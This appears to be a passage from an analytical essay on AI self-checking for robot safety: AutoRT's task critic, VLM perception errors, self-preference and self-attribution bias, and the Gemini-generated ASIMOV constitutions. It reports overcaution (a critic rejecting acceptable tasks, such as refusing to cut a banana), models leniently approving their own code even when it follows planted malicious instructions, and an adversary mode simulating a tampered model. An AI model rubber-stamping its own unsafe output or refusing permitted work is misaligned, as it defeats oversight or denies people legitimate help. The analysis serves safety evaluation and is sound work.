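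Zhang suggests that the agreement comes from a shared way of training image encoders, which turn images into numbers for the language model. CLIP, the best-known example, learned by matching images to captions. The 2024 question set MMVP contains questions about pairs of images that look different to people but that CLIP encodes almost identically. Such pairs are a version of the utensil problem inside the model. If an encoder gave exactly the same numbers for a spoon and a knife, no language model attached to it could tell them apart, even though the system receives the image.

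But the questions could also explain some of the agreement. If an object is large and distinctive, any model may recognise it through the blur. If a question asks about a spoon and there isn't one, blurring another part of the image shouldn't change the answer. The detector nearly always found something to blur on POPE, so cases like this could make several models look insensitive to the blur on the same questions even if none of them has made an error.

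To find out where the visual information was lost, Zhang took 83 images on which one Qwen model was insensitive and trained a simple classifier on each model's encoder output. The classifiers could tell blurred images from clean ones 72% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the encoder output contained information about the blur. But the models' most likely answer changed on only 2% to 11% of the same images. Detecting blur is easier than identifying a blurred object, so the experiment doesn't prove that the encoders had recognised the object.

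Insensitivity also doesn't reliably predict error. On POPE, Qwen3-VL was wrong on 10.5% of the questions in its least sensitive fifth and on none in its most sensitive fifth. On MMVP, it was wrong on 15% of the least sensitive fifth and 25% of the most sensitive. These figures leave out answers that the software could not interpret, which were two thirds of one Qwen model's answers on POPE. A correlation of 0.40 between sensitivity rankings doesn't mean that the models' mistakes are correlated to the same degree. Zhang found only 11 questions across the three benchmarks on which three of the models were all insensitive, confident and wrong.

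A developer could use the same method to flag possible errors, by blurring the object and checking whether the critic's verdict changes. Zhang's results suggest this would work unevenly. On the three perception benchmarks, low sensitivity typically distinguished wrong answers from right ones little better than chance. It did much better with the largest Qwen model on science questions, but those are very different from deciding whether to pick something up.

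### Familiar objects with an unfamiliar detail

Expectations about familiar objects give a clearer example of different VLMs making the same mistake. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of well-known things, for example by adding a third leg to a chicken or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They then asked five VLMs (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) neutral questions, such as how many legs the animal had.

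All five models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the full test, with its altered pictures, their average accuracy fell to 17%, and about 76% of their answers matched what a person would expect of the ordinary object. The models from Google and Anthropic were wrong about all 91 altered animals. If one of them had served as describer and the other as critic, the critic would not have corrected any of the leg counts.

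Each of the five models gave the expected answer on between 74% and 77% of the questions, so any two of them must have both given it on at least 48%. The real overlap may be far greater, but the averages alone aren't enough to determine it.

A critic usually gives verdicts, so Vo and colleagues' yes-or-no version is closer to its job. For example, they showed the models a picture of a five-legged animal and asked whether it had four legs. The models averaged 100% accuracy on the original pictures and 25% on the altered ones, below the 50% expected from guessing.

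The models seem to have had the information they needed. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of image encoders, and it judged the number of legs correctly about 95% of the time. This is stronger evidence than Zhang's blur test that encoders can hold details that the final answers don't reflect, because the classifier had to extract the detail the question asked about.

An office robot could come across a drinks bottle filled with cleaning fluid, or a pen with a blade at one end. Each is dangerous because of how it differs from the usual object. Vo and colleagues also built grids in which one cell broke the pattern of its neighbours. The models described that cell correctly only 22% of the time, and 43% of their answers followed the surrounding pattern. A single knife in a tray of spoons might cause the same kind of mistake, although the study didn't test this.

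These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But Vo and colleagues later found the same failures in GPT-5 and Grok 4. *Seeing What Is Actually There*, a benchmark from July 2026, still reports that VLMs may fail to use visual evidence when it conflicts with what they have learned to expect.

### Asking the same model again

The easiest second check is to ask the same model again. When Vo and colleagues ran each experiment five times, average accuracy varied by less than one percentage point. Telling the models to double-check their answers, or to rely only on details in the image, helped only slightly. Showing a model examples of animals with extra legs did not help, and some models responded by questioning whether the examples were correct.

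On part of the test, accuracy rose to about 40% as the models wrote longer chains of reasoning, then fell as the chains grew longer still. Asking a model how sure it is may not help. In Zhang's experiments on POPE, models' reported confidence barely correlated with how much their answers depended on the relevant part of the image.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aha Moment Revisited*, tested whether VLMs can pick out their own best answers. Each model produced four or eight answers to a question and then chose one, either with the image or from the text alone. Most of the questions involved geometry or other mathematics, and the models were all small and either belonged to the Qwen family or were derived from it.

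Taking the most common answer was more accurate than letting the model choose with the image in 19 of the 20 main comparisons. Leaving out the image when the model chose raised accuracy in ten comparisons, lowered it in nine and made no difference in one. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models chose better without the image, but these results suggest that it had no consistent effect. The same may not be true for a robot, because the text of a mathematics problem often contains much of the information needed to judge an answer, whereas "pick utensil" contains very little.

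Voting doesn't solve the robot's problem either. If a model calls the knife a spoon nearly every time, the most common answer will be "spoon".

Changing the image helped more than repeating the question. When Vo and colleagues removed the background from their altered pictures, or changed it substantially, average accuracy rose from 17% to 38% and the share of expected answers fell from about 76% to 35%. A robot could do something similar by cropping the image around the object before sending it to the critic. But the models were still wrong more often than right, and a tight crop could cut out a person standing next to the object.

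Letting the model decide when to take a closer look worked less well. With tools for cropping and zooming, o4-mini's accuracy rose only from 23% to 25%, and it used the tools on fewer than a third of the questions. Accuracy did improve as it spent more time using them. For a robot, it would make sense to have fixed software supply the close-up every time, because a confident model may not zoom in. The critic could still misread the close-up. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) keeps the picture and question fixed, changes only the view of the evidence, and finds that a model may not use the relevant information even when a new view exposes it.

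Words in the image can make the mistake more likely. When Vo and colleagues added the subject's name to an altered picture, such as "Adidas" on a four-striped logo, accuracy fell by another two to six percentage points. This is a reason to show the critic the image without the describer's label, at least at first. Software could then compare the objects the critic names with the describer's list and skip the task if they disagree, although both lists may contain the same wrong name.

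Training may improve how well models use an image, but only if someone checks that they perceive it correctly. *Improving Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Perception Verified Self-Training* (2026) compares ways of training a VLM on its own reasoning. Two earlier methods lacked this check, and the resulting models gave explanations with no visual details or with invented ones. Adding the check reduced the invented details. A company that trains its critic on the critic's own past verdicts could run into the same problem if it checks only whether each verdict was right.

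### What a better input can repair

Sending the original image, adding a viewpoint and adding depth data each correct different mistakes. None of these studies compared all three on a robot, so the table gives predictions based on how each mistake arises.

| Describer's mistake | Same image sent to the critic | Another viewpoint | Depth data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls a knife a "utensil" | Can repair it, if the critic recognises the knife | Helps if the blade was hard to see | May show the shape, but not the sharpness |
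| Lists an object that isn't there | Can repair it | Can repair it | Can show that the space is empty |
| Omits an object hidden behind another | Cannot repair it | Can repair it, if the new view reveals the object | Cannot repair it from the same position |
| Misreads an image with motion blur | Unlikely to repair it | Can repair it, if the new image is sharp | May help if the sensor was still |
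| Takes an unusual object for a familiar one | Often fails | Often fails if the object was already clear | Helps only if the difference affects shape or size |

The original image is the most useful input to add for a critic like AutoRT's, because it removes the limit that the proof imposes. With the image, the critic can distinguish a kitchen with a knife from a kitchen with a spoon even when both have the same description. But the image doesn't show what the camera failed to capture. If the robot was moving when it took the picture, the describer and the critic will both work from the same blurred image, so taking a new picture is better than examining the old one again.

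Another viewpoint helps with objects hidden behind a box or lost in glare, but to check the describer properly, the critic needs a view that the describer did not use. IVE's proposer and verifier receive the same two camera views, so neither can see anything hidden from both cameras. A new angle also does little to correct errors caused by the model's expectations, since a model that mistakes a modified pen for an ordinary one may do so from either side.

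Depth data gives the distance from the camera to each visible surface. AutoRT's robots had a depth sensor, which Ahn and colleagues used to place objects on the map of each building, but the critic's prompt contains no depth readings. Depth readings could rule out one of the prompt's examples, picking up a shadow, because a shadow has no height above the surface it falls on. They could also show that an object is too wide for the gripper. They can't show whether a bottle contains water or cleaning fluid, and the bottle's glass may cause false readings.

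## When a language model vets its own proposals

Sending the critic the camera image would help it detect hazards that the description leaves out, but it could still approve a bad task that is clearly worded. For example, "Use the scissors to cut a piece of paper on the table" gives any critic enough information to apply the rule about sharp objects. Whether AutoRT's critic applies it depends on how a language model interprets the rules, and that model is probably the one that proposed the task.

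Ahn and colleagues tested the critic in ordinary scenes and in scenes they had filled with hazards. They didn't use a critic that runs on a different model in either test, so the results can't isolate the effect of sharing a model. From the published counts, readers can still work out several things not reported in the paper, including how many good tasks the critic rejected.

### Ordinary scenes

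The ordinary test used all 259 tasks the proposer wrote for a sample of 64 scenes. Ahn and colleagues labelled 228 of them acceptable (88%) and 31 unsuitable. The critic accepted 214 tasks, of which 200 were acceptable, so the acceptable share rose to 93%. It rejected 17 of the 31 unsuitable tasks (55%) and accepted the other 14.

If 228 tasks were acceptable and only 200 of those got through, the critic wrongly rejected 28, or 12%. It rejected 45 tasks in total, so most of its rejections were mistakes. Still, it could tell good tasks from bad ones to some extent, since its miss rate and false rejection rate add up to 0.57, compared with 1 for a critic that guesses. It cut the share of unsuitable tasks from 12% to 6.5%. The 55% catch rate is a rough figure because it is based on only 31 unsuitable tasks, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 73%.

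"Unsuitable" covers both unsafe tasks and tasks the robot can't do, and the paper doesn't report how many of each there were. Attempting a task that needs two arms wastes a few minutes, while attempting one with a knife could injure someone. The critic's miss rate for dangerous tasks alone could be well above or well below 45%.

The critic missed 14 unsuitable tasks, all of which came up for teleoperation, and the human operators rejected every one. This is the paper's only evidence about how a later check performs on cases the critic got wrong. Operators have a different source of information, since they can look at the room and know from experience what the arm can do. But with only 14 cases, an operator who missed 19% of such tasks would still have about a 5% chance of catching them all. The paper also doesn't report whether the labels were separate from the operators' decisions. If tasks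 were labelled unsuitable because an operator refused them, the perfect score is very weak evidence that operators catch the critic's mistakes.

### Scenes with hazards

For the adversarial test, Ahn and colleagues set up five scenes with lifelike toy animals, sharp items and people. They gave the proposer three different prompts. The unsafe prompt described the robot's job as disassembling an office and included examples such as "take hand and twist it". The minimal prompt was the normal teleoperation prompt without the constitution, and the third prompt included the constitution. The critic then judged the same proposals with and without the constitution in its own prompt.

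| Constitution in the critic's prompt? | Proposer's prompt | Bad tasks rejected | Bad tasks accepted | Acceptable tasks accepted | Acceptable tasks rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Unsafe | 4 of 36 | 32 | 11 | 2 |
| No | Minimal | 12 of 41 | 29 | 5 | 4 |
| No | Constitution | 2 of 15 | 13 | 26 | 9 |
| Yes | Unsafe | 34 of 36 | 2 | 13 | 0 |
| Yes | Minimal | 35 of 41 | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| Yes | Constitution | 10 of 15 | 5 | 25 | 10 |

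In the last row of this table, the share of bad tasks rejected is 10/15, but the paper gives 26/39. The proposer with the constitution wrote 50 tasks, 35 of them acceptable, which leaves 15 bad ones. The critic accepted 30 tasks, 25 of them acceptable, so it accepted 5 bad tasks and rejected the other 10. Both fractions equal two thirds, so the published 67% is still right. The paper also gives 26/39 as the share of acceptable tasks left by the critic without the constitution, and someone probably copied it into the wrong cell.

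Without the constitution, the critic rejected a larger share of the acceptable tasks than of the bad ones for each of the three proposer prompts. Its prompt still contained the 14 worked examples, some of which cite rules by number, but none of the examples involves a sharp object. In the one scene for which the paper prints the replies, this critic accepted all five tasks that involved scissors.

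Adding the rules changed the result substantially, even though the model and the tasks stayed the same. In the last pair of conditions, where the samples are smallest, the number of bad tasks rejected rose from 2 to 10 out of the same 15. Regardless of how many tasks were rejected in both conditions, a paired exact test gives a p-value below 0.04, so a change at least this large would occur less than 4% of the time if the rules made no difference. Changing the prompt helped little in the coding experiments of Nogueira and colleagues, but their prompts differed only in style, whereas here one prompt contained rules that the other lacked. A model can catch its own bad proposals when its second prompt contains information that was missing from its first.

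### Fewer catches when both stages have the rules

With the constitution in its prompt, the critic caught 94% of the bad tasks from the unsafe prompt, 85% from the minimal prompt, and 67% from the proposer that also had the constitution. Ahn and colleagues don't discuss this decline, but one possible reading of their table is that the proposer and the critic have difficulty judging the same tasks. A proposer given the rules leaves out the violations it can recognise, and a critic with the same rules and probably the same weights may well miss the rest.

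The counts of bad tasks that survived both stages fit this reading. When neither prompt contained the rules, 29 of 50 proposals were bad tasks that passed the critic. Adding the rules to the critic's prompt alone reduced this to 6, and adding them to the proposer's prompt alone reduced it to 13. If the proposer's rules had removed the same proportion whether or not the critic also had them, using them in both prompts would have left fewer than 3. The actual number was 5, only one fewer than with the rules in the critic's prompt alone.

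The proposer's rules still helped, raising the number of acceptable tasks that got through from 8 to 25 (p < 0.001). AutoRT picks at random from the tasks that get through, so the share of bad ones also matters. That share was 43% with the minimal proposer and 17% with the constitutional one, but the difference could be due to chance because it rests on only 14 and 30 tasks (p = 0.13).

The evidence that the critic's catch rate fell at all is weak. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the true catch rate were the same for both sets of tasks. Comparing 34 of 36 with 10 of 15 gives p = 0.018. But the unsafe prompt called for blatant hazards, which any critic with rules should catch. The minimal prompt offers a fairer comparison, and 35 of 41 against 10 of 15 gives p = 0.14. The test also assumes that the tasks are independent, but half of the ten printed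 tasks are about the same pair of scissors, so a critic that gets the scissors right gets credit five times. The true uncertainty is therefore larger than either p-value indicates.

Another possible explanation is that the tasks a careful proposer still lists are harder for any critic to judge, or so ambiguous that people would disagree about the labels. The false rejections are some evidence for this. With the constitution in its prompt, the critic wrongly rejected 1 of the 22 acceptable tasks from the other two proposer prompts, but 10 of the 35 from the constitutional prompt (p = 0.04). If the critic had repeated the proposer's judgement, it should have approved these tasks, because a proposer with the same rules had just listed them. A mix of wrong approvals and wrong rejections is more typical of borderline cases.

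In the printed scene, the critic with the constitution rejected every proposal to pick up or move a fire extinguisher because it was too heavy, but accepted one to rotate it and check the label. The rule forbids lifting anything heavier than a book, and turning an object isn't lifting it. Two sensible people could label that task differently. The 15 bad tasks may also have included proportionally more impossible tasks and fewer dangerous ones, since following a rule against knives is easier than judging what one arm can manage.

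The fall in the catch rate is consistent with shared difficulty, but it doesn't show whether the tasks were hard for this particular model or for everyone. The deployed AutoRT system had the constitution in both prompts, as in the ordinary test, so its catch rate was probably closer to 55% or 67% than to the 94% from the unsafe prompt.

### Rules and facts that the model gets wrong twice

A model might approve its own bad proposal because it misinterprets a rule the same way when proposing and when vetting. Some of AutoRT's rules could be misread like this. The constitution forbids tasks that involve "humans, animals or living things", yet one of the critic's worked examples accepts watering the plants. The wording covers plants, though the developers presumably didn't intend it to. When Ahn and colleagues asked for gardening tasks, the proposer suggested removing dead leaves from a plant.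 A critic prompted with the watering example would probably accept that task.

Other proposals broke a much clearer rule. In a test of whether a person could steer the proposer, the prompt included the question of how it would clean up a mess. The constitution forbids the robot from interacting with electrical objects, but the proposer suggested unplugging a cable from the electronics on a desk and coiling it up. The proposer may not have classified the cable as an electrical object, or the request to clean up may have outweighed the rule.

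*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives some idea of how consistently models apply a concept. After a model answered a question about a concept correctly, it wrote further questions on the same concept and graded its own answers. Some of those answers were deliberately wrong, so a model could not score well by approving everything. The reported error score was 0.62, where 0 is perfect and 1 is chance, which means the grades were right about 69% of the time.

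Inconsistency of this kind sometimes helps a critic. If the model misapplies a rule when proposing a task but applies it correctly when vetting it, the second call catches the mistake. But comparing a model's answers with its own grades can't reveal a misunderstanding that affects both equally, which is the kind that produces joint misses.

Missing knowledge has the same effect as a misread rule. If a model can't estimate how much a fire extinguisher weighs, asking it again won't help. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that foundation models struggle with the physics of objects and a particular robot's capabilities, and say they ignored this for simplicity.

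Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured how much this matters in other fields. They had 37 models both solve problems and check solutions on nine problem sets, ranging from Sudoku to graduate-level science. Their main measure, verifier gain, is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. By this measure, AutoRT's critic gained about 5 percentage points in the ordinary test.

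Models gained least from checking their own answers. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers, and did not gain more from self-checking. Checking helped more with Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics, where a reader can test an answer step by step. It helped less with questions of fact, because anyone who knows enough to check the answer could have given it.

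A model can check AutoRT's one-arm rule mostly by reasoning through the task, but to check the weight rule it mostly needs to know how heavy the object is. Self-checking should therefore be better at catching two-handed tasks than heavy ones, though no published test of AutoRT separates the two.

Newer models may gain less from checking their answers afterwards because they already check them while answering. Lu and colleagues searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of the answers from the Qwen3 family and 73% of those from DeepSeek's models, but in only 1% to 2% of those from two older families. They suggest that this is why the newer models gained so little from a separate check. Something similar could happen in a robot. AutoRT's proposer prompt includes a promise not to list any task that breaks the rules, and a model that reasons at length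 before it answers may use that promise to vet its own list. This would improve the list but leave fewer mistakes that the critic could recognise.

### Planning puzzles where self-critique works

Self-critique can work very well under the right conditions. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) tested it on Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a hand rearranges stacks of blocks. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a plan, judged whether it was correct, and tried again if it decided the plan was wrong, up to ten times. On problems with three to five blocks, the share of correct plans rose from 49.8% to 89.3%. A perfect checker in place of the model's own critique would have raised it to 91.5%, so the model's mistakes in judging its plans made little difference to the result.

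The difference came from the prompt's instructions, which told the model to look up the conditions required for every action in the plan, check whether they held, and write down the resulting arrangement of blocks. Bohnet and colleagues then removed parts of the prompt and measured the results on 1,000 slightly larger problems, for which about 56% of first plans were correct.

| Critique prompt | Correct plans after up to ten revisions |
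|---|---|
| Definitions of the actions and step-by-step instructions | 79.5% |
| Step-by-step instructions only | 74.4% |
| A request to verify each action | 64.0% |
| A general request to verify the plan by reasoning | 57.5% |

When the model was given only the general request, its check had practically no effect. The model wrote out its reasoning, so reasoning alone was not enough to make the check useful.

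AutoRT's critic works more like the bottom row, or worse. Each of its sample answers begins with a collection method or the word "reject", and a reason appears only after a rejection. A language model writes from left to right, so a reason written after the verdict can't change it. A better prompt might ask the critic to list the objects in each task, estimate their weight, count the hands and check for blades and wiring before deciding. This change would be easy to make, and the Blocksworld results suggest that it could help a lot with rules that depend on the wording of the task.

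It would do much less for rules that depend on the room. A Blocksworld problem states the position of every block, but AutoRT's critic receives no description of the room. Physical rules such as "heavier than a book" are also vaguer than the puzzle's, because books vary in weight, whereas a block either has another block on top of it or doesn't.

Taking a majority vote over five critiques also raised the share of correct plans on the larger problems, from 79.7% to 84.6%. But repeating the question did little for the VLMs that miscounted legs, because they gave nearly the same answers each time. A developer can run the critic several times on the same tasks to see whether its verdicts change, since more votes will not help if they don't.

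Even in these favourable conditions, the model's most common remaining error was accepting a faulty plan, and it very rarely rejected a correct one. The models date from 2024, and the smallest one tested, Gemma 2 27B, did not improve on Blocksworld.

### Preference for its own text

A third possibility is that a model judges a proposal leniently because it wrote it. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using mathematics, factual questions and programming, where they could check the answers. Each judge compared its own answer with another model's, without being told who had written which. When the largest Qwen2.5 model was wrong and the other model was right, it still chose its own answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on factual questions. In mathematics, though, about 97% of its choices in favour of itself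 were correct, because its answers were usually right.

The 86% may reflect a bias toward the model's own answers, but it could also reflect the model's inability to solve the problems. A model that got a problem wrong will often rate a wrong answer as convincing, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two explanations by replacing the judge's wrong answer with a different model's wrong answer to the same question. The judges preferred the substitute nearly as often. This control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured.

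The remaining self-preference varied widely. On one set of factual questions, the largest Qwen2.5 model favoured its own wrong answers by an extra 19 percentage points, while a small Llama model showed almost no extra preference. When GPT-4 judged news summaries, it favoured its own inferior summaries less often than it favoured other models' inferior summaries. Chen and colleagues had found that asking the judge to reason first reduced harmful self-preference, but with the new control Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent effects, and some Qwen models became more biased.

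Both studies asked judges to choose between two answers, whereas AutoRT's critic judges each task on its own against written rules. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is closer to the critic's job, because its judges decide whether an output meets a stated criterion. It compares how often a judge wrongly passes its own output with how often it wrongly passes the output of unrelated models. For nine judges, the ratio ranged from 0.71 to 1.16, so some wrongly passed their own output less often than that of unrelated models. If AutoRT's critic had the highest of these ratios, its 45% miss rate would have been about 39% for an unrelated model's proposals. The bias was slightly stronger for negative criteria, which is relevant because a robot constitution consists mostly of things the robot must not do.

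The length of a proposal also matters. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) treats the style of a response as one possible source of self-preference, and a proposal as short as "pick sponge" leaves little room for style. Proposals for teleoperation are longer, sometimes whole sentences, and might carry some trace of the model that wrote them. Models may also rate text more highly when it is predictable to them, but "pick up the cup" would be predictable to most language models, not just the one that wrote it. For short tasks like these, misses are more likely to come from a misread rule or a missing fact than from self-preference.

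### Judging in the same conversation

The layout of the conversation can matter more than the words. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the risk or correctness of code and of actions on a computer. Sometimes the code or action appeared in a new conversation, as something a user had submitted for review. At other times the model rated its own work in the same reply that produced it, or when asked in a follow-up question.

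The models were more lenient when they rated their own action in the conversation that had produced it. In one setting, they became five times more likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions planted in a file. In a test on software repairs, a model in a new conversation rated a working repair higher than a faulty one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model gave the rating in answer to a follow-up question, and to 89% when it gave the rating in the same reply as the repair. Extra reasoning didn't consistently help. Telling the model in a new conversation that it had written the code made little difference, so the bias seems to come from continuing the conversation rather than from knowing who wrote the code.

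AutoRT largely avoids this problem, at least in the published prompts. The critic starts in a new conversation, and its prompt presents the proposals as a question from a person who wants to know whether the robot can do them. A robot whose planner writes a task and rates its safety in one reply would be more exposed to the problem. Moving the rating to a new conversation would require some extra computation, because the model would have to process the rules again.

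A developer could easily overlook this bias. When Khullar and colleagues tested a model on repairs that another model had written, it scored 99%, even in the formats that had made it lenient towards its own repairs. A planner might therefore do well on a prepared list of unsafe tasks and still approve unsafe tasks it proposes itself.

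## When the same models write the safety rules and the tests

A prepared list of unsafe tasks has another weakness if the planner's own model family wrote it. Suppose no model in the family recognises a swollen battery as dangerous. The planner might propose picking one up, and the critic might accept the task. If the same family wrote the constitution and the safety test, probably neither will cover swollen batteries. The robot could then get a perfect score on the test and still pick up the battery.

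AutoRT's developers wrote its constitution by hand. A year later, two of them and colleagues at Google DeepMind used Gemini, the company's main model family, to write both rules and test questions. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduces the resulting test, ASIMOV. It covers semantic safety, meaning common-sense limits such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove.

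### How Gemini produced the scenes and the rules

The largest part of the test with human labels consists of edited photographs, which the team made in four steps.

1. Software picked a random frame from videos that robots and people with head-mounted cameras had recorded in homes and offices. These scenes were harmless.
2. Gemini 1.5 Pro suggested a change that would make the scene riskier, such as adding a small child next to the robot.
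3. Imagen 3, Google's image generator, made the change.
4. Gemini looked at the new picture and wrote several contexts for it, each with desirable, neutral and undesirable instructions. In the same reply, it wrote rules to prevent the undesirable ones.

Context matters because an instruction to cut a table leg with a chainsaw may suit a demolition robot but not a robot butler. In one published example, Imagen edited the picture, and Gemini wrote that the robot was a chef with a customer waiting. Gemini also wrote the instruction to leave the kitchen with the stove on. It then judged that instruction against 384 rules, which were apparently also generated, and found a violation. People supplied the correct answer, that the instruction was undesirable.

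A language model built a constitution from thousands of such rules by going through them one at a time. It added a rule only if the list did not already cover it and the rule caused no ethical conflict. In a second procedure, auto-amending, the model generated a situation in which following a rule would be wrong, then rewrote the rule to allow for that situation. For example, Asimov's ban on injuring humans would stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the amended law refers to minimising harm.

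In principle, amending continues until the model can't generate another exception, so a rule's final form depends on which exceptions the model can find. The invented situations also became questions in another part of the benchmark, which covers ethical dilemmas.

Sermanet and colleagues kept the pictures, instructions and rules used for writing constitutions separate from those used for testing, so a constitution can't score well by repeating a test answer. But if neither Gemini nor Imagen ever generates an example of a certain hazard, that hazard will be missing from both sets.

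### What the 84.3% measures

The test set has 2,273 instructions, and people voted on whether 1,140 of them were undesirable. To score a constitution, the team put it in Gemini 1.5 Pro's prompt and asked whether each instruction violated it. A violation counted as a verdict of "undesirable". The alignment rate is the share of verdicts that match the human labels.

The team also ran an adversary mode, prompting the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still obey its constitution. This simulates a model that someone has tampered with. The headline rate of 84.3% is the average of the two modes.

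| Rules in the prompt | Written by | Normal mode | Adversary mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Three Laws of Robotics | Asimov | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Nine rules | Anthropic | 86.4% | 69.8% | 78.1% |
| The same nine rules, amended ten times | Anthropic and Gemini | 87.9% | 74.0% | 80.9% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | Gemini | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

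Over 90% of the best constitution's lead over the model without rules comes from adversary mode. In normal mode, which is closer to how a robot would usually run, the lead is 4.1 percentage points. That comparison isn't quite fair, because a model with no constitution can't be asked about violations, so the team asked it whether the instruction was undesirable, which they acknowledge is a vaguer question.

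The winning constitution beats Anthropic's nine rules by only 1.3 points in normal mode, or about 15 questions if every label counts equally. Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 constitutions on these questions, so the winner's position is probably partly due to luck.

The 87.7% accuracy rate measures how often the model agreed with people about written instructions, not how many accidents it prevented. Desirability also includes preferences that have nothing to do with injury. The rate combines misses with false rejections. If half of the instructions were undesirable, the model could have missed about a quarter of those and wrongly rejected nothing, or it could have caught them all and wrongly rejected about a quarter of the rest.

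### Gemini and GPT-4 Turbo on the same questions

If tests written by Gemini favour Gemini, a model from another company should do worse on them. Sermanet and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on one part of the benchmark, which Gemini had written from hospital injury reports.

| Rules in the prompt | Written by | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89.7% | 90.6% |
| Three Laws of Robotics | Asimov | 87.6% | 92.0% |
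| Nine rules | Anthropic | 90.9% | 91.7% |
| Do what is best for humanity | Anthropic | 91.1% | 91.3% |
| 3 rules, amended twice | Gemini | 90.0% | 89.7% |
| 12 rules, amended ten times | Gemini | 92.3% | 91.3% |
| 6 rules | Gemini | 94.7% | 93.2% |

GPT-4 Turbo did slightly better without rules and with all three human-written sets, while Gemini did slightly better with all three sets it had written. There is therefore no sign that Gemini has a general advantage. Perhaps a model follows rules more accurately when they are in its own family's words. But most of the gaps are around one point, and this part of the benchmark has only 163 human labels, so chance could easily explain the pattern.

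The models' similar scores don't rule out shared errors either. The questions covered only hazards that Gemini had described, so neither model could lose points for missing a hazard that Gemini had left out. The published rates also don't show whether the two models got the same questions wrong.

### A hazard missing from both

Suppose a robot will meet 1,000 hazards, and the model family that writes its rules and tests can predict 900 of them. With these rules, the critic catches 95% of the 900 but only 30% of the other 100. The test contains only predicted hazards, so the measured catch rate is 95%, while the true rate is 88.5%.

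Now suppose the developers improve the rules until the critic catches 99% of the imagined hazards. Its test score is then 99%, but its true rate is only 92.1%, because it still misses 70 hazards that the test doesn't cover. Those hazards now make up 89% of all its misses, up from 61%. As the critic's score rises, the test reveals less about the mistakes that remain.

Some hazards are hard to depict. A hotplate that is switched on but not glowing looks like a cold one. The written context can include the fact that it is on, but this gives the critic information that a robot's camera might not provide. Gemini's suggestions also had to start from ordinary homes and offices. The published examples lean towards the dramatic, such as an instruction to grab a chainsaw and swing it around, although a robot in an office is more likely to encounter a badly stacked shelf.

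Rules and tests can also both leave out something that a robot should do. *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force* (2025) notes that developers of constitutional prompts have not evaluated them on well-meant tasks that need forceful contact with a person. Helping someone out of a chair might be one. In the paper's experiments, adding Asimov's first law to the prompt reduced harm but also made models less able to learn helpful, forceful skills. A test without such tasks would show the reduction in harm but not the reduced ability to learn these skills.

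Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, because none is a perfect barrier. A test written by the same model family that supplied the planner, the critic and the rules is a poor way to find hazards that get past every safeguard.

### What people and hospital records add

Human labels correct errors of judgement. If Gemini writes an instruction that it classes as harmless and people vote that it is undesirable, the label records the human vote, and any model that gives the same answer as Gemini loses a point. But people can only judge the scenes they are shown, so their votes would not have added a missing hazard, such as a swollen battery, to the test.

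Sermanet and colleagues recognised that generated questions might have unforeseen biases, so they also collected 59 pictures and 159 instructions by hand. A model can often answer the generated questions from the text alone, but it has to look at the picture for handmade ones such as "Place finger under this". A text-only critic like AutoRT's might do well on the generated questions and would have to guess on the handmade ones. The benchmark's statistics list no human votes for the handmade set, so it's unclear how much that set contributes to the 84.3%.

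The hospital reports supply accidents that a model might not have imagined, because they happened to real people. In one case, a 10-year-old was given synthetic dye instead of medicine. The reports come from a sample of about 100 emergency departments in the United States, and the team drew on 338,265 cases from 2023.

These reports also provide the best evidence against the strongest version of the worry. Gemini derived its robot constitutions entirely from the edited pictures, yet they improved answers to the questions based on hospital cases. Six generated rules raised Gemini's own score on those questions from 89.7% to 94.7%, and GPT-4 Turbo's from 90.6% to 93.2%.

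The hospital questions still depend partly on Gemini, which turned each report into a story and chose the actions to ask about. The reports also describe accidents that people had, mostly without robots, so they probably include few cases of hands caught between the joints of a robot arm. They also leave out damage to property.

Seven further questions came from outside the company. Another team had tricked a self-driving model into dangerous actions, such as driving into a bus, and Sermanet and colleagues asked Gemini to check the resulting commands. Given a careful prompt, Gemini judged all seven correctly, both with no constitution and with twelve generated rules. After ten rounds of amendments to those rules, it judged five correctly. Seven questions are too few to show that amending does harm, but outside questions like these could help test whether amendments improve results only on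 the model family's own tests.

### Whether people can repair the rules

A person can read a written constitution and add what is missing, which is an advantage over a model's training. Sermanet and colleagues recommend that people review every generated constitution before use. One generated rule was to avoid touching door handles without adult supervision, which a reviewer could delete for an office or keep for a hospital. In a live demonstration, the model did not allow someone to cut a banana because of a rule protecting fragile items. People can easily notice and fix false rejections of this kind.

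An omission is harder to notice, especially in a long document, because the reader has to think of the hazard without being prompted. The best-scoring constitution has about 298,000 characters, or roughly 50,000 words, and few people would read all of it closely. A version with 32 rules and about 12,500 characters scored 82.3%, only two points lower. The shorter version seems the better choice for a company that wants people to find the gaps.

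### Later versions of ASIMOV

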